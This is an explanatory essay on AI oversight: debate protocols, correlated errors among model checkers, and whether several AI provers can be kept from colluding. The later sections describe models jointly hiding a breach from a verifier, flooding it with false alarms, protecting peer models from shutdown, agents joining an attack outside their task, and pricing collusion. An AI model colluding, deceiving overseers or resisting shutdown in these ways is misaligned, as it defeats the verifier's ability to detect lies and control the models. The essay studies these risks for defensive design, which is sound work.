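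They also describe a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process many times. If the answer is false, some of the subclaims will be false too, but the debater doesn't know which.

The judge then sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other suspects has an error somewhere. An honest long argument attacked by a dishonest critic looks much the same. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with that power. For many questions, this removes most of the advantage of examining only one small part of a huge argument.

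Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step, so that Bob can check them all. This restricts it to arguments short enough to write out in full.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that keeps the zooming in but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

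1. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's estimates for the new subclaims fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support. Alice gains points if the new estimates are off in the direction she predicted and loses the same number if they aren't. In the final round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with the truth. Later rounds are worth more points. If the stakes triple each time, for example, the first three rounds are worth 3, 9 and 27 points, so a win in the third outweighs losses in the first two.

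In the RSA example, Bob could give each of Alice's two statements a probability of 50 percent. To win points, Alice would have to know which estimate was too high, which requires knowing something about the factors that Bob doesn't. If neither can locate the flaw, Alice's predictions are no better than coin tosses and she scores about zero on average. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can get a positive score, so she does better by telling the truth.

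A suitable argument has to be *stable*, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. This is a serious restriction for the company records. Suppose a single breach makes the firm an offender, and Alice splits "the firm is clean" into 100 claims about batches of 100 records. If Bob lowers the probability that each batch is clean from 100 to 99 percent, and the batches are independent, the probability that the firm is clean falls to 37 percent. The protocol would reject this argument even if the firm were clean. An argument is more likely to pass if it has many independent pieces of evidence and its conclusion still holds if a few of them fail.

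The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrected an error in the main theorem caused by its definition of stability. The corrected soundness statement is that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with a comparable amount of computation. This holds even for unstable arguments, so instability can keep the protocol from producing useful answers but doesn't make it accept false ones. The statement requires an honest estimator, so it doesn't apply if Bob, the estimator, helps Alice, the prover, by giving every false subclaim a high probability.

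Bob also has to know what Alice knows, according to Irving's reply to a reader's comment on his post with Brown-Cohen. The reader had asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the condition can be met if, for instance, both are the same model, and that the protocol can fail if Alice is stronger or very different. This makes it harder to reduce shared errors in the usual way, by using models with different training. Two copies of one model meet Irving's condition, but they are also likely to make the same mistakes and to predict each other's choices.

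In the same discussion, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments, because she thought the protocol didn't solve her original examples. She pointed out that rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw is safe, but the hard part was always accepting the honest ones among them. Irving agreed that experiments would be needed to find out how often stable arguments exist.

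### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models on the full prover-estimator protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, instead of human judges, checked each final subclaim several times and decided by majority vote.

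Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. It updated the estimator after every iteration, using the squared difference between the estimator's probabilities and the judges' verdicts. It updated the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth iteration.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better, with rewards close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 percent at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

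Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and write that the agents settled into uninformative strategies. The result shows that a proof about equilibria doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. But a prover that updates every fifth iteration gets at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and a prover that barely changes hasn't clearly settled into any equilibrium. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the models were small, the debates short and the verdicts noisy, and that they didn't test deliberately hidden flaws. Much more capable models might behave differently.

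The experiment also didn't test whether competition makes an opponent honest. In the theory, Bob's score is the negative of Alice's, and honest estimates are supposed to emerge because they win. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to match the judges' verdicts, so the pressure to be honest came from outside the game. They propose to go further next time by training the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, then freezing it before the prover starts to learn. That could show whether a prover learns to argue well against an honest estimator, but not whether two models that both train on the game would learn not to challenge each other's lies.

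## How much a second model adds when errors are correlated

A verifier who can't count on an honest prover may still hope that several models won't all make the same mistake. Suppose three models check the company's records without intending to deceive, and each misses 10 percent of the breaches. One correct report is enough, because an expert can check it. A breach stays hidden only if all three models miss it, and how often that happens depends on how much their errors overlap.

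### The chance that every checker misses

If the models' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply. When each model misses 10 percent of breaches, the probability that three models all miss a breach is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. For five models, it is 0.001 percent.

Checkers' errors are not independent when some breaches are harder to spot than others. Let the difficulty d of a breach be the share of comparable checkers that would miss it. Then n checkers all miss that breach with probability dⁿ, and the joint miss rate is the average of dⁿ over all breaches. Hard breaches dominate this average. If half the breaches had a difficulty of 0.2 and the other half 0, each checker would miss 10 percent, and two checkers would both miss 2 percent, rather than the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent.

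In the *beta-binomial model*, difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Each checker's miss rate is a/(a+b). The correlation between two checkers' misses is 1/(a+b+1), where 0 means that one checker's misses carry no information about the other's and 1 means that both miss exactly the same breaches. A miss rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.25 give a = 0.3 and b = 2.7. The chance that three checkers all miss is then

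0.3/3 × 1.3/4 × 2.3/5 = 1.5 percent.

Multiplying by two more factors, 3.3/6 and 4.3/7, gives a 0.5 percent chance that all five checkers miss the breach. Each factor is the chance that the next checker misses a breach that all the earlier ones missed. That chance rises from 10 percent for the first checker to 33, 46, 55 and 61 percent for the next four, because each miss is further evidence that the breach is hard to detect.

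After n checkers have missed the breach, the next one catches it with probability 2.7/(n+3), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The joint miss rate therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^2.7. Once there are many checkers, doubling their number divides the rate by about 6.5. If errors were independent, the rate would fall exponentially, and each extra checker would divide it by ten.

Some breaches may be impossible for any of the models to catch. Suppose all n models read the records through the same scanning software, which drops some pages. If the missing pages hide a breach with probability c, and each model otherwise misses it independently with probability m, then all n miss it with probability c + (1−c)mⁿ. Adding models shrinks the second term toward zero but can't bring the total below c.

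The table compares the three cases. In the last column, c is 2.7 percent and m is 7.5 percent, which gives the same miss rate and the same correlation between pairs as the beta-binomial column.

| Checkers | Independent errors | Beta-binomial, correlation 0.25 | Common cause, correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
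| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The last two columns are identical for two checkers but differ by a factor of 27 for ten. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) proves more generally that, for three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together.

These figures assume that the verifier can check a report. Correlation is more harmful if the verifier has to rely on a majority vote instead. In the beta-binomial case, a vote of three checkers misses 6.8 percent of breaches, and even an unlimited number of voters would miss 3.4 percent, because more than half of all checkers miss those breaches.

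### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The cost of writing a program several times limited the method's use, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again.

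The method relies on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Every student worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

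The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, whereas we would expect only about 127 such cases from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree angle. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this made more than one program fail on the same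 case only eight times.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why writing programs separately doesn't ensure that they fail independently. Their model is the general form of the difficulty argument above, without the beta distribution. The probability that two separately written programs fail together is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, so they fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In one of their examples, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen are actually needed.

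Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they tested and didn't claim that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result matters for AI models because it doesn't depend on shared training data or copied code. In a first analysis, all the common faults they identified involved programs from both universities.

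### Measurements on language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if wrong answers were chosen at random. On Hugging Face, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

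Part of this overlap comes from shared origins. On Hugging Face, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

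Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among more capable models. Shared developers don't explain the trend, because the researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Harder questions explained little of it. Similarity between models also distorts how they judge each other's answers. A large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

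Two models can give the same answer for different internal reasons, so their internal activity might reveal more independent judgements than their answers do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They compared the models' answers about whether claims were true with the outputs of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity.

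Both outputs in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time, against 9.1 percent for probes. To explain the difference, Gorbett and colleagues split the joint error rate into two parts:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first part is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and it fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent. The second part is the extra overlap from correlation, and it barely moved, from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those of the outputs, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.25.

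Choosing models from different families also helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, joint errors rose slightly.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The models' errors remained strongly correlated even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, so items that divide people do not fully explain the correlation.

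Chen measured the all-wrong rate for larger groups of recent models and found 5.2 percent for 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and 7.9 percent for 18 models on hard programming problems. These rates are rough because they rest on only 17 and 5 questions. A mistake in an answer key would also look like a question that every model got wrong.

Multiple-choice questions can conceal failures that all models share. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, Chen found ten that every model got wrong when writing its own answer, but essentially none when the models could choose from a list. One reason is lucky guessing. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, the chance that none would be right is below one in a million. A model that correctly guessed "breach" would help a verifier only if it could also identify the offending record.

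### What each measure leaves out

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. This shows whether the models tend to give the same wrong answer, but not how often both are wrong. The measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions such as "does this record show a breach?", because there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

Goel and colleagues use chance-adjusted agreement. They subtract the agreement rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy from the observed rate, then divide by the largest possible difference. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with 90 percent accuracy agree 82 percent of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91 percent of the time, their score is 9/18, or 0.5. Unlike the correlation of errors, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.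 It also accounts for the models' confidence.

Neither chance-adjusted agreement nor error correlation is enough to calculate the joint miss rate. For the pair in this example, both measures equal 0.5, and both models are wrong on the same 5.5 percent of questions. For a pair with the same scores in which each model is 60 percent accurate, that figure is 28 percent, so a verifier who compared only the scores would think the two pairs were equally safe.

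Kohli converts the average correlation ρ between n judges into a number of "effective votes", n/(1+(n−1)ρ). By this formula, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The formula uses only correlations between pairs, so it gives ten checkers 3.1 effective votes in both the beta-binomial and the common-cause columns of the table, even though their joint miss rate is 0.1 percent in the first and 2.7 percent in the second.

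How an error is defined can also create correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

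That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for all three models, which pushes their errors in the same direction. Suppose half the questions resolve to yes, and two models each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 30 and 70 percent. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

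Most of these measures also need correct answers to compare against. If the people who wrote those answers share the models' biases, the measured overlap can be wrong without any warning, according to *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026). Gorbett and colleagues do without correct answers by asking models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the shared error.

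### When a model can choose where to fail

All these measurements are averages over test questions, so they predict joint misses in use only if new cases resemble the test cases and the models behave the same way on both. Eckhardt and Lee's model likewise assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution.

Suppose the verifier plants 10,000 breaches in old records as a test. Each model misses 1,000, and both miss about 100, as expected if their errors were independent. The verifier then gives them the real records, and both leave out record 6,412 because reporting it would lower their reward or because they are coordinating. The chance that both omit that record is close to 100 percent, and the test results don't rule this out. Even if the models would lie about one planted breach in 100,000, a test of 10,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a case.

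Even models that are not deceptive can all miss the same error if someone else chooses the inputs. A company with access to the verifier's models could reword the description of an illegal payment until none of them flagged it. The correlation between the models' errors on ordinary records would not show how easy it is to find such a wording.

Even for ordinary errors, testing can't establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli made this argument about safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show with 95 percent confidence that two checkers fail together less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million cases with no joint failure. A high measured correlation between models' errors is a good reason to distrust their agreement, but a low one doesn't limit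 the damage from deliberate lies.

### Why different models are still useful

A second model can still catch many ordinary mistakes, including about two thirds of the first model's in the beta-binomial example. In Gorbett and colleagues' work, the second probe caught only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's errors. That reduction is still large enough to justify adding a model if the expense is small compared with the harm from a missed breach.

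The gain from a second model depends heavily on whether the verifier can tell which model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. A verifier who could recognise a correct answer would close most of the gap between 84.3 and 98.4 percent.

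However, the verifier has only 100 expert judgements for checking flagged records. If a model wrongly flags 1 percent of the 10,000 records, checking those false alarms uses all 100. If a second model wrongly flags a different 1 percent, checking those records would take another 100.

Voting can also work if the models are well chosen. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Chen found that voting among models of unequal quality usually lost accuracy, because weaker models outvoted the best one. When the models were similar in quality, voting among three of them beat voting among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. A verifier should therefore look for accurate models first, then test which of them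 miss different cases on the task, instead of assuming that different brands are enough.

Giving the checkers different methods could help more than giving them different developers. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate shared difficulty with two coins that both land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If each condition is equally likely, both land tails together 26 percent of the time, slightly more than the 25 percent for independent coins. If one coin's rate is 40 percent when the other's is 60 percent, and vice versa, both land tails together only 24 percent of the time. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that deliberately different designs can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones in this way.

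For the company records, one model might read the descriptions of payments while another compares the amounts with bank statements. A vague description would then mislead only the first model, and a missing statement only the second. Different methods don't guarantee independent errors, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that their errors were still correlated.

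## Whether collusion among provers can be prevented

Models that use different methods are less likely to share a mistake, but they can still tell the same lie. Since at least 2015, AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether good design can prevent such collusion. Some expect any group of sufficiently capable systems to collude against its overseers. If they are right, adding more models to a review does not protect the verifier from lies.

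### Drexler's conditions

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a verifier could use several superintelligent systems to check each other without trusting any of them. The people who build the systems control most of the circumstances that make collusion easy or hard. According to Drexler, collusion becomes harder when:

- many systems take part, so that more of them have to join the lie
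- the lie fails unless every system supports it
- the systems have different histories and opposed aims, for example because some of them compete to find faults in the others' work
- each system answers once and can't see most of what the others do
- the systems lack common knowledge of their situation, so that none can count on the others to see the same opportunity.

Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, also lists limits on the channels through which the systems can communicate.

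For the company records, several different models would propose verdicts, and others would look for breaches the proposers had missed. None of them would remember earlier cases. Drexler thinks developers already have practical reasons to build systems this way, because competing proposals and critics improve the answers, and fixed models without memory give more stable results.

Drexler wanted to refute the claim that capable systems will always collude, and one arrangement that prevents collusion would be enough to do so. But a verifier has to know that its own arrangement prevents collusion.

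Drexler complained that nobody had spelled out the case for inevitable collusion. He quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the argument "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that he might be able to assess them if someone made them explicit. Drexler later said that dismissing such a promising approach would require something close to a theorem.

### Yudkowsky's reply

When Drexler restated the argument in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, replied to him. Yudkowsky imagined 20 systems that are much smarter than their overseers and would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He thought it would be hubris for the overseers to expect betrayal, because the systems would look for a way to cooperate and might find one the overseers never considered.

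Yudkowsky suggested one way systems could cooperate without exchanging messages. Each system considers the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimates how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough. Human overseers can't join because they can't predict the systems well enough. If they could, he added, they could simply negotiate with a single system.

Drexler had considered something similar in 2019. He wrote that isolated systems clever enough to infer each other's existence would also infer that some of the others were quite unlike them and served as judges or competitors. They should then conclude that a joint lie was too risky. This argument works only if the judges and competitors would expose the lie, and Yudkowsky argues that they might prefer to join it.

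Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to build systems whose job is to catch each other lying, because the skill they need to reason about other minds and deception also helps them predict whether the others would go along with a lie. This creates a tension in Drexler's list, since giving the systems opposed aims can also make them better at predicting each other. The tension is weaker if the critic checks the work instead of its author, because comparing record 6,412 with the law doesn't require reasoning about the other model.

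Neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler offered a proof. Yudkowsky accepted that some groups of systems wouldn't cooperate, and that current training methods might produce such groups while the systems were still fairly weak. But he doubted that weak systems could do enough to prevent a disaster caused by stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler replied that such systems could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and testing defences. A verifier checking only whether a firm broke the law needs to know whether the models it uses can already predict each other well enough to collude, and can leave aside whether weak systems could prevent a disaster.

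In 2022, one advocate of an "open agency architecture", a plan to build safe AI from many bounded parts, found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of systems but agreed with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate. The advocate expected collusion in those games to become almost certain as the players approached superintelligence.

### Rivals with a common interest

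Drexler's argument is strongest for models with no goals beyond the task, because zero-sum scores then leave them nothing to gain from colluding. Models that also have other goals can benefit from the same lie even when their scores are opposed.

Suppose Alice and Bob are scored as in the earlier debate example. If only one model reports the breach in record 6,412, it takes 1 point from the other, and if their reports match, both score 0. This time, a successful lie is also worth 3 points to each of them, perhaps because the company would stop using both models if it learned of the breach. The table shows their total payoffs, with Alice's first.

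| | Bob reports | Bob hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reports** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Alice hides** | −1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Alice expects Bob to hide the breach, she gets 3 by hiding it too and only 1 by reporting it. It is therefore now a Nash equilibrium for both to hide the breach, which it wasn't when only the scores counted. It is also an equilibrium for both to report it, because Alice loses a point by hiding it if Bob reports.

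Alice's choice therefore depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to hide the breach. If that probability is p, hiding earns her 3p − (1 − p) on average and reporting earns her p, so hiding is better when p is above one third. In general, if the winner of the game takes r points from the loser and a successful lie is worth v to each model, hiding pays when p is greater than r/v. The verifier can rule out the joint lie by making r larger than v. However, it doesn't control v, which depends on what the models want, and it may not know what that is.

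Models with very different goals can still benefit from the same lie. In the 2022 discussion, one participant argued that systems with unrelated long-term goals would be enemies, because only one of them could end up controlling the world. Another replied that they would still have a reason to cooperate against humans who could switch them both off. Suppose each system values its own victory at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If they work together against the humans and then toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average, whereas each gets 0 if they betray each other and the humans switch both off.

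Yudkowsky endorsed this reply. He accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might not cooperate, but doubted that current training methods give developers enough control over a system's goals to build such a pair.

### Coordination without communication

The same payoffs show why Drexler wants many systems. Suppose 20 models review the records and the lie fails if any of them reports the breach. Alice should hide the breach only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all 19 others will hide it too. If the others decide independently, each would have to be at least 94 percent likely to hide it, compared with 33 percent when Alice had only one partner.

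This protection largely disappears if the models make the same decisions. If the other 19 are copies of a single model and always make the same choice, they count as one partner, and the threshold falls back to one third. Drexler accepts that copies may support each other's lies, and that a verifier must sometimes treat them as a single source of information. In one experiment, Keppo and colleagues (2025), whom Idowu and colleagues cite, found that using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models.

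The number of provers also matters less if a lie can succeed without all of them supporting it. When the verifier takes a majority vote, 11 liars out of 20 are enough.

A model needs some idea of who the other models are to predict what they will do. The verifier can withhold their names and keep each model from seeing the others' reports. But a model that receives a legal report to review can easily guess that other models will review it too, and it can use its own reasoning to predict theirs. This works best for copies, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Predictions about a model with different training and a different task are less reliable, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on superintelligent systems being able to predict each other despite these differences.

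### When the verifier can't tell which report is true

Drexler's list depends on the assumption that one defector can break a conspiracy. This assumption holds when only one model names a record, because the verifier can have the record checked.

Colluding models can make a harmful record much harder to find by raising false alarms. Suppose that one truthful model out of 20 flags the harmful record, 6,412, but also flags 100 harmless records by mistake, while the other 19 deliberately flag 101 harmless records each. The verifier has 100 expert judgements and can't tell which model is truthful, so it checks five flags from each. It then has only about a 5 percent chance of checking record 6,412. If it knew which model to trust, it could check all but one of that model's flags. Penalties for false alarms may discourage this tactic, but the verifier must design them so they don't also silence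 honest models that make mistakes.

A truthful report helps even less when no single record can settle the question. If one model answers that the company's payments as a whole suggest bad faith and 19 answer that they don't, the verifier has only a minority opinion. If it always accepted a lone accusation, any one dishonest model could get an innocent firm condemned.

Like debate, Drexler's design needs at least one truthful model, even when reports are easy to check. Using more models, training them differently and giving them opposed aims can make it more likely that one is truthful, but cannot guarantee it.

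### How models treat one another

Models sometimes put another model's interests ahead of their own task. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models would act for another model's benefit in seven work settings. In one setting, a model could give up its place in a queue for computing power so that another model could make progress. In another, a model managing a second model that was receiving abusive comments could comfort it or complain on its behalf. Averaged across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted in the other model's favour 38 percent of the time, and the other four models did so 27 to 32 percent.

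Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped models from their own family more often than they helped other models, while Grok 4.3 helped its own family less often. Averaged across the settings, the difference was at most 13 percentage points for any model.

In one setting, the researchers tested the effect of a model's label separately from that of its actual identity. Claude shared resources in 51 percent of cases when the other model was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15 percent when it was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a significant effect. Claude's explanations rarely mentioned the other model's identity. When it shared with a supposed relative, it usually said that sharing was efficient, and when it refused another model, it usually said that it wanted to focus on its own task.

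This suggests that a verifier should at least hide each model's name from the others. That may not be enough, because earlier work cited by Cassel and colleagues found that models acting as judges can favour their own outputs. Future models may also be better at recognising related models from their writing.

The study doesn't show that models would lie to an overseer for each other. Comforting another model or giving up a place in a queue deceives nobody, and the researchers can't tell whether concern for the other model caused the behaviour. The setting closest to oversight asked a model to watch a hostile conversation between two agents and decide whether to intervene. Claude favoured its own model family in that setting, but the result did not replicate. Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established a link between this kind of regard for other models and collusion in current models.

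Other work that they review comes closer to oversight:

- *Peer Preservation* (2026) found that all eight frontier models it tested acted to protect another model from being shut down, without instructions to do so.
- Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, and sabotaged each other when they had conflicting objectives.
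- In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, roughly 700 agents joined an attack that was outside their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and attributed this to "a general inclination to help their peers".

Anthropic's result supports two of Drexler's conditions, since an open channel led to collusion and opposed aims led to conflict. The Hugging Face incident counts against relying only on having many agents. It also shows that agents don't always act to maximise their own scores, because some risked theirs to try techniques that could help the others. Commentators disagree about whether the agents acted from something like altruism, from reasoning about what similar agents would do, or from habits learned in training.

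There is also evidence that models don't cooperate by default. According to Cassel and colleagues, *CoopEval* (2026) found that current frontier models usually betray each other in games unless they have a mechanism such as a binding contract. Gundlach's *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (2026) found that models generally reject bargains with rogue AIs. That test was exploratory, cost less than $20 to run, and measured what models say they would choose, which may differ from what they would do.

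### Agents that set prices

Markets offer a simple way to measure coordination without messages. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to supply. Fully competing firms would each charge about $1.47, and a monopoly that owned both would charge about $1.93. The researchers measured *profit gain*, which is 0 at the competitive level of profit and 1 at the monopoly level.

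| Conditions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition (calculated) | $1.47 | 0 |
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told that their behaviour would be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximise profit, with another copy imposing fines | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Monopoly (calculated) | $1.93 | 1 |

The warning and the fines reduced the average profit gain, but by less than the uncertainty in the results. Telling the models not to collude raised prices, and profits fell because the models set prices badly, so both the firms and their customers were worse off. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, a more capable model. The models' written reasoning was a poor indicator of how much they were colluding.

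Two models that both overcharge by mistake would earn more than competing firms, so the study is too quick to treat any profit above the competitive level as evidence of collusion. This small model clearly made such mistakes. When the researchers described the task as an abstract mathematics problem, the models charged an average of $2.83 and earned less than they would have under full competition. Some of the apparent collusion in the main experiment may therefore be shared error.

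The researchers answer doubts about realism by arguing that their simple market makes collusion harder, since real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand that help firms coordinate. That argument doesn't carry over to oversight, because the experiment used two copies of one model that met 300 times and could respond to each other's prices. Drexler lists small numbers, similarity, repetition and observable actions as conditions that favour collusion, so the result fits his argument. The models also had no verifier to deceive. Two provers that each submit one report on a firm would have far less chance to learn to cooperate.

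### Methods borrowed from cartel enforcement

Governments have long broken up conspiracies between firms that don't trust each other. Idowu and colleagues review the methods governments use and ask how each might apply to AI agents. Some apply well, but several depend on the conspirators differing in ways that copies of one model don't.

Sealed bidding is among the easiest anti-collusion measures to adapt. In an open auction, cartel members can see when one of them breaks the agreement and punish it at once, but sealed bids let a member undercut the others before they notice. Regulators can also restrict what firms tell each other. For example, the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing price increases they might not carry out, because the announcements could signal their intentions to competitors. A verifier can similarly collect all the models' reports at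 the same time, without showing any model the others' reports. This makes a pact between different models harder to enforce, but it is less effective against collusion between copies of the same model.

New competitors can also break up a cartel. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012 and forced them to respond. A verifier can do the equivalent by adding a model with a different origin. Agencies rotate inspectors to stop them from growing too close to the firms they regulate, but replacing one copy of a model with another does not bring in an outsider, and neither does adding a copy.

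In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the fine for charging above the market average increased. That fine was easy to apply because everyone could see the prices. But a verifier can't fine two models for falsely reporting that a firm is clean until it knows the report is false.

Leniency and whistleblowing schemes, which reward a conspirator for exposing the others, try to solve this problem. They depend on each member's fear that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues identify several difficulties in applying this to AI:

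- Models may file false reports to earn the reward, and checking them can overwhelm the verifier.
- Models may take turns to collude and confess, so that they profit from both.
- A model that learned to collude through training may have no awareness that it is doing so, and therefore nothing to confess.
- Models that remember an informer may punish it later.
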